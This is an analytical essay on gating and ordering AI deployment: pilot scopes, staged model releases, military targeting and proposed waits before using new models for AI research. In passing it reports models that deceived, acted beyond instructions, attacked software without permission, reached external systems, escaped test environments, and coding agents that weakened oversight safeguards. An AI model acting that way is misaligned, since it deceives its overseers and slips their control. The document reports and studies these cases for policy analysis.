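Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, turns this lesson into a rule that an organisation should approve a use only at a stated scope, never "AI for refunds" in general. The scope includes how much authority the system has, how closely people check it, the size and number of its transactions, where it works and whom it affects.

Evidence from one use never carries over to a system with more authority or weaker human checks. An AI that recommends refunds, an AI that pays them after a person approves each one, and an AI that pays them by itself up to a limit would therefore need three separate decisions. Evidence can carry over to a larger volume, but only up to six times the original and only if the organisation has stated and tested its reasons for expecting the same results.

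An expansion has to meet two standards, one for risk and one for value, and high value cannot make up for failing the risk standard. The organisation extends the pilot if the evidence is insufficient and redesigns the use if the risk is too high. A test of the safeguards counts as evidence for only 180 days.

In Srivastava's main example, which uses invented figures, a company tests a refund system on 300 cases a day and wants to expand to 1,644. One case in 100 is an improper refund that would cost $200, and the company will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the improper refunds among them.

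| | Pilot | Proposed expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 300 | 1,644 |
| Expected yearly loss with no review | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Share of improper refunds that staff must stop | 0% | 75% |
| Share that staff would stop | 85% | 31% |
| Expected yearly loss with review | $32,850 | $827,820 |

The pilot would stay within the limit even without any review, so its success doesn't show whether the reviewers could handle the expansion. At 1,644 cases a day, they would see only 36% of the cases. Since they catch 85% of the errors in the cases they see, they would catch about 31% of all errors. The existing staff could support about 920 cases a day. To reach 1,644, the company would need to review 1,451 of them.

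In the most valuable design that Srivastava considers, automated checks send doubtful cases to a person. This design would bring in about $2.0 million a year, but it fails because its expected loss is 11% over the limit. Cutting the volume to 1,400 cases a day brings the loss within the limit and lowers the value to about $1.7 million. The decision at a gate can therefore be to expand slightly less than planned, and this is often the best choice.

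The scheme also tests safeguards against rare events by having the company plant improper requests and count how many get through. If reviewers catch all of 59 planted requests, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of requests like those. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3/59 is about 5%. Waiting for real improper requests would take much longer. If one request in 100 were improper, the company would need 7,211 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing 59 improper ones. However, planted requests cannot reveal a kind of fraud that nobody at the company has thought of.

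Waymo could similarly stage 59 freeway closures on a test track. Even if the car stayed out of all 59, it could still enter as many as one closure in 20, which would be far too often for a large fleet. Waymo would therefore need many more trials or a good argument based on how the software works.

Srivastava tested the scheme only on invented cases, and its thresholds are provisional. The ban on using evidence from one level of autonomy to justify a higher one is also stricter than it needs to be. In Utah's acne pilot, the first 100 cases show how often a physician rejects the AI's choice, and that rate is still informative once physicians start checking choices after they are carried out. The early cases cannot show how much harm an error does when nobody stops it in time. A company can partly get around the ban by running a more autonomous system in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions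 that nobody carries out.

### Gates on whole models

AI developers also use gates to decide whether to release a model at all. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It first published only the smallest of four versions, then released the larger ones in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it published the largest.

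The staged release of GPT-2 gave outside researchers time to study the model and build tools to detect its writing. But OpenAI had not said beforehand how much misuse would stop the next release, and it could not recall a model that people had downloaded. Misuse of a small model was also weak evidence of how people would misuse a larger one that wrote more convincingly. And other people could release a similar model before OpenAI did. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the largest model, after spending about $50,000 on computing. GPT-2 is very weak by the standards of 2026, and the fears about it look exaggerated in hindsight, but developers still release models in stages.

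In September 2026 OpenAI used a gate to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. This was a setback for the company, which had a developer conference the next day.

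OpenAI kept the underlying model and continued training it, so Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* described the decision as a delay. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problem. But retraining a model until it passes creates the same difficulty as restarting a count of clean cases, particularly if the developers know what the tests contain. The pass would be more convincing if the developers had never seen the final tests.

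*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) agreed with the decision but objected that OpenAI had made it. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. All of these people work for or govern the company that profits from a release. Jackson also cited tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by Britain's AI Security Institute. In simulations, the model created fake identities and attacked software projects without permission more often than previous OpenAI models had. The institute published these results after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

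A gate at release can also come too late because a capable agent is often first used inside the company that built it. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began rewriting its safety rules. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

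Releasing a whole model doesn't distinguish between its uses, though some can be safe and others dangerous. The access tiers that followed Project Glasswing are closer to Srivastava's approach because they set different conditions for different users.

### Formalities and closed gates

A gate between one use and the next becomes a formality when no result would stop the move. This can happen without bad faith. A physician who has approved 900 sensible acne prescriptions only glances at the next one. A manager who has already hired staff for the expansion reads an ambiguous result as a pass. American utilities went further and ordered dozens of reactors before there was any evidence from the first full-scale plants.

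A perfect pass rate doesn't prove that a gate is a formality, because the applicants may all be good. Srivastava's planted requests can show whether it is. Utah could add 59 plainly wrong prescriptions to the physicians' queue and intercept any that they approved. If the physicians caught them all, the clean record would deserve some trust. If they missed 20, the record would be better evidence of poor reviewing than of a good AI. The state could repeat the test without warning every few months, at little cost.

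Other gates never open, sometimes because the required evidence can't be collected at the scale allowed before the gate. Suppose a clinic may use an AI on 20 patients a week and can expand only after showing that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000. It would need 30,000 cases without a serious error, which would take nearly 29 years. The regulator could instead approve a series of steps, each large enough to collect the evidence for the next. This problem is harder for heritable embryo editing, because only a birth can finally establish safety.

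The people who judge whether a product is ready can also cause delay. An official who approves a harmful product may lose a career over it, but the people who would have benefited from a product that never arrived usually don't know they missed out. AquaBounty first approached the FDA in 1995 about a salmon it had genetically engineered to grow faster. The FDA's scientists had concluded by 2010 that the fish was safe to eat, but the agency didn't approve it until 2015. AquaBounty closed its last salmon farm at the end of 2024. The wait was not its only trouble, since many shops had refused to stock the fish.

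*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as the normal way to regulate new technologies, so that the rules change as evidence comes in. A gate can include periodic review by setting a date on which the judge must approve the expansion, refuse it with reasons, or name the evidence still missing. Approval should not be automatic on that date, since a company could then get it just by waiting. With an invasive gene drive, which nobody has a tested way to reverse, the judge might reasonably refuse at every review.

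## Who sets the order, and whether competition lets it hold

A limit on deployment does little if competitors can avoid it. Utah can limit a prescribing AI to 100 patients at first because the state signed an agreement with one company about one use. Nobody signed such an agreement for AI as a whole, so each company and ministry took up the use that suited it.

AI was deployed in a different order from the one a cautious planner would have chosen. Such a planner would probably have started with scientific tools and AI that gives a second reading of medical scans. Coding assistants would have come soon after, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Chatbots for adults would have followed, then agents once people knew how chatbots fail, and then companions. Choosing targets in war and using AI to build stronger AI would have come last, if at all, because mistakes there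 are the hardest to undo.

| Use | Early landmarks | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Military targeting | Project Maven starts sorting drone video in 2017 and helps pick targets for American air strikes by 2024 | More video than Pentagon analysts could watch |
| Companions | Replika, 2017; Character.AI, 2022 | Subscriptions, and users who come back every day |
| Science | AlphaFold's protein structures, 2020 to 2022 | DeepMind's research aims, with Google's money |
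| Coding | GitHub Copilot, 2021 | Plenty of public code to learn from, and customers willing to pay |
| General chat | ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI's wish for feedback, then a contest for users |
| Agents | OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code, early 2025 | Finished work sells for more than advice |
| AI research | Agents doing a large share of the work inside AI companies, 2026 | The wish to build the next model sooner |

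The order in which AI uses were deployed partly matches the one a planner would have chosen, since AlphaFold came before ChatGPT and coding came early. The two orders differ most on military uses and AI companions. Companies that sell AI companions bear little of the harm if a lonely user becomes dependent, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear little of the harm they cause deploy too early.

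Competition also does much to set the order. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and within ten weeks Google had announced a rival, Bard. When a company holds a product back, its developers may also leave to build a similar one elsewhere. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, left in 2021 after the company refused to release it, and founded Character.AI.

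### Leaving AI in the laboratory for longer

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would have preferred a different order. Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, a digest of his August 2025 Guardian interview, quotes him as saying that, if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold. He had already argued against moving fast in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, an interview from the weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

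AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which once took biologists months or years of laboratory work to find. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results, according to Fortune (2026). It is hard to fault as a first use because few people object to it, biologists can test doubtful predictions, and it can't be turned into an AI companion for children.

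Its benefits take a long time to reach patients, though. Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that builds on AlphaFold, still had its cancer drugs in preclinical testing in February 2026, more than five years after AlphaFold's breakthrough. A public that had seen only science-first AI would have gained little from it by then.

Funding is a bigger problem for the plan. Chatbots brought in the revenue and investment that paid for larger general models, and those models now do science themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. A planner who allowed only narrow tools might have gotten several more tools like AlphaFold but a much later start on mathematics by AI. That may have been a good trade, since a narrow tool cannot plan a cyberattack.

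Hassabis also had no control over the order other companies chose, and only partial control over his own company's. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he obtained a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that the pledge is no longer in place and that Google now sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries.

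### What wide release taught

OpenAI's reply to the science-first view is iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says people need to "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems". Real use also exposes faults that the company's own tests miss.

Some evidence supports both claims. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, which OpenAI's tests had not caught. Lawmakers also learned from ChatGPT's release. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added some in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared.

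But users can report only what they notice. They spotted the flattery quickly because it was on their screens, but they could not have spotted a slow effect on how teenagers make friends. The update had also reached a vast number of people before anyone complained, when a trial with 10,000 volunteers might have found the same fault.

The public's education has also been patchy. Three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", although its systems could already do far more. People had learned much more about the product they were using than about what was coming. This weakens the claim that early uses prepare society for later ones, and the evidence is stronger for coming from a company that has every reason to believe the claim.

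### One model, many uses, many developers

An order of deployment is hard to enforce when one model can serve many uses. If a developer decided to offer homework help this year and medical advice in three years, patients would describe their symptoms to the homework helper. The developer could train the model to refuse medical questions, but it would have to recognise all of them, including those phrased as homework.

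Rivals make the order harder to keep. If each developer able to offer a contested use has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of holding it back for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 33% with five developers and 11% with ten. Anthropic expected rival models comparable to its restricted cyber model within six to twelve months, so the number of developers able to offer a use can rise quickly.

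Real developers do not decide independently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this in his argument for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

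Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by staying at the front, Anthropic pushes others to compete on both better practices and more powerful AI. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the quality of the practices others copy, which Mowshowitz thinks are woefully inadequate.

Once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, its developer can no longer control which uses come first. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it. Any order that depends on refusals therefore lasts only until an equally capable model is available for download.

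### Five levers

Licences work well when a use has an operator and a place. California could remove freeways from Waymo's permit and keep city streets. A chatbot has no such boundaries, so a government would have to license the model itself and decide which models are powerful enough to need a licence. A bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026 set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the true frontier. Ordinary companies do eventually cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

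Usage policies are the terms a developer sets for its customers. A developer can use them to rule out a particular use with little effort, but it can also rewrite them, as Google did with its military pledge, and it often cannot see whether a customer obeys.

A developer can open a dangerous capability to some people before others by using safeguards that differ by user, as in Project Glasswing. These safeguards fail if an approved user loses control of an account or a rival offers the same capability to everyone.

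Governments and large companies can also influence the order through what they buy. A health service that pays only for AI tested in a published trial gives developers a reason to run trials. But procurement doesn't prevent a contested use when the buyer wants it. Thousands of Google's employees protested in 2018 against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and the company let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, mainly Palantir, a data analysis company.

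Liability gives a developer a reason to postpone its most dangerous uses without any official having to rank them, and Gans generally prefers it to restrictions imposed in advance. But liability does little about harms that are too large for any company to pay for or that nobody can trace to their source. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

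### Maven and the war in Iran

Military AI began with a fairly mild use. Maven's early software labelled vehicles and buildings in drone video so that analysts had less to watch. By 2026 the system, now built by Palantir, was helping to choose bombing targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

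Who or what caused that strike is disputed. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts could all be partly true. If a database still listed a building as military after it had become a school, software could correctly match the building to the record and an officer could confirm the match. The children would have died even though the software worked as designed. The case against AI would then be that it let people act on old records faster than they could check them.

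The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. His answer shows why usage policies are weak in war, since a supplier cannot tell whether a customer kept to the terms if it cannot find out what its model did.

A human decision doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams had shared the work and prepared nothing beforehand, each would have had 72 minutes per target. They may have had far longer, because armies often compile target lists months before a war. Investigators would need to know how long people spent on the Minab record and what the system showed them.

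The other ways of controlling the order are also weak here, because the state is the buyer, regulator and user, it can keep the evidence secret, and foreign victims can rarely sue in American courts. A planner who wanted targeting to come last would have needed a treaty, or at least a legislature willing to attach conditions to the funding.

### AI companies as their own first customers

AI companies are often the first users of their own models, and their use of these models for research has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

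The averages hide large differences between tasks and between researchers. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, compared with $23,000 at the 90th percentile. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they have become better at choosing suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

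Anthropic's figures point the same way. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that this index relies partly on ratings by Claude. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR's finding did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

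Internal research looks uncontroversial mainly because outsiders do not see it. The people it might affect have not consented, and errors may take a long time to show. It is also harder to reverse than it seems, since a company can quickly switch off an agent but cannot easily remove what the agent contributed to a later model.

In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. The next month California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, its agents escaped from testing environments. Except for liability, the levers described above do little to constrain such use, because they mostly apply when a model reaches a customer.

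Internal use can also support protective work. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The tally measures people's effort, not whether the models became safer.

When OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate warning about the dangers. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

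### A wait before the next model

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would directly change the order of uses. After a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using that model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Meanwhile, the company could still use the model for other purposes, so research on stronger AI would no longer come first.

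The delay to AI progress would be shorter than the wait, because the company would keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. In a 75-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 25 days. If the new model would multiply the speed by ten, the same wait costs 60 days. The rule therefore delays progress most after a sudden leap, which is when caution is most useful.

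Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a much more detailed model to estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research now while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

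A waiting period also ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything, so it would be a weak safeguard by itself. Amodei pairs it with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training or releases. These measures would have to supply the evidence for deciding whether to proceed.

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes three of the largest developers pleading for strict limits on the same day. Developers might do this to shape the rules in their favor or because they are worried, so the request is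 weak evidence of their motives.

The terms are more informative, because a wait that applies only to models well beyond the previous frontier delays the leading companies most and start-ups not at all. Sacks's charge is weaker against this rule than against compulsory audits and resident evaluators, which a company with 10,000 employees can afford more easily than one with 50. The rule's effect would depend largely on who decides what counts as "significantly greater".

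Sacks had made a different objection in September, after the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He said the companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He was partly right, and Anthropic has since acted alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

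But 14 days is far less than Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the difference to pressure from investors, who had first bought the company's shares on a public market that month. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer badly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. That gain is small, but the wait would also give the company practice in withholding a model from its most tempting use.

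The gap between 14 days and 60 is some measure of how much competition shortens the wait. A company that waits alone loses ground to rivals, but a common rule would make them all wait. Congress may take up such a rule in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that it would have to survive a presidential veto. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers.

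### What planners cannot know

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which uses should come first. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, argues that nobody can. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, still called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. Lasers now carry telephone calls, read barcodes and cut tissue in surgery. An official who had ranked their uses in 1964 would have missed most of the important ones.

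Even a use that looks disappointing may lead to something better. Mechanical telephone switches put many American women who worked as operators out of work, and those who found other jobs tended to earn less. Younger women entering the labour market found work elsewhere, and the switches led to today's digital networks. A government that had delayed the switches to protect the operators might have delayed those networks too. EIG would rather help the workers who lose out than slow the technology.

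In Gans's model, a planner who fears the leading technology may be right to improve it further instead of moving researchers to an alternative, which could also turn out to be harmful. Suppose each improvement to a technology is worth 1, and the technology turns out to do harm of 1.5. Society should abandon it if it has been improved once, but keep it if it has been improved twice, because it then has a net benefit of 0.5.

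The knowledge objection is very strong against a plan that permits only officially listed uses, but much weaker against postponing a few uses whose dangers people can already describe. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. They did not need to know the best use of lasers to do this, and the ban did not delay eye surgery. AI is a harder case because surgeons and soldiers may use the same model.

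Delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a future model would save 10,000 lives a year, the 25-day delay in the earlier example would lead to about 685 preventable deaths. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much danger the delay would remove.
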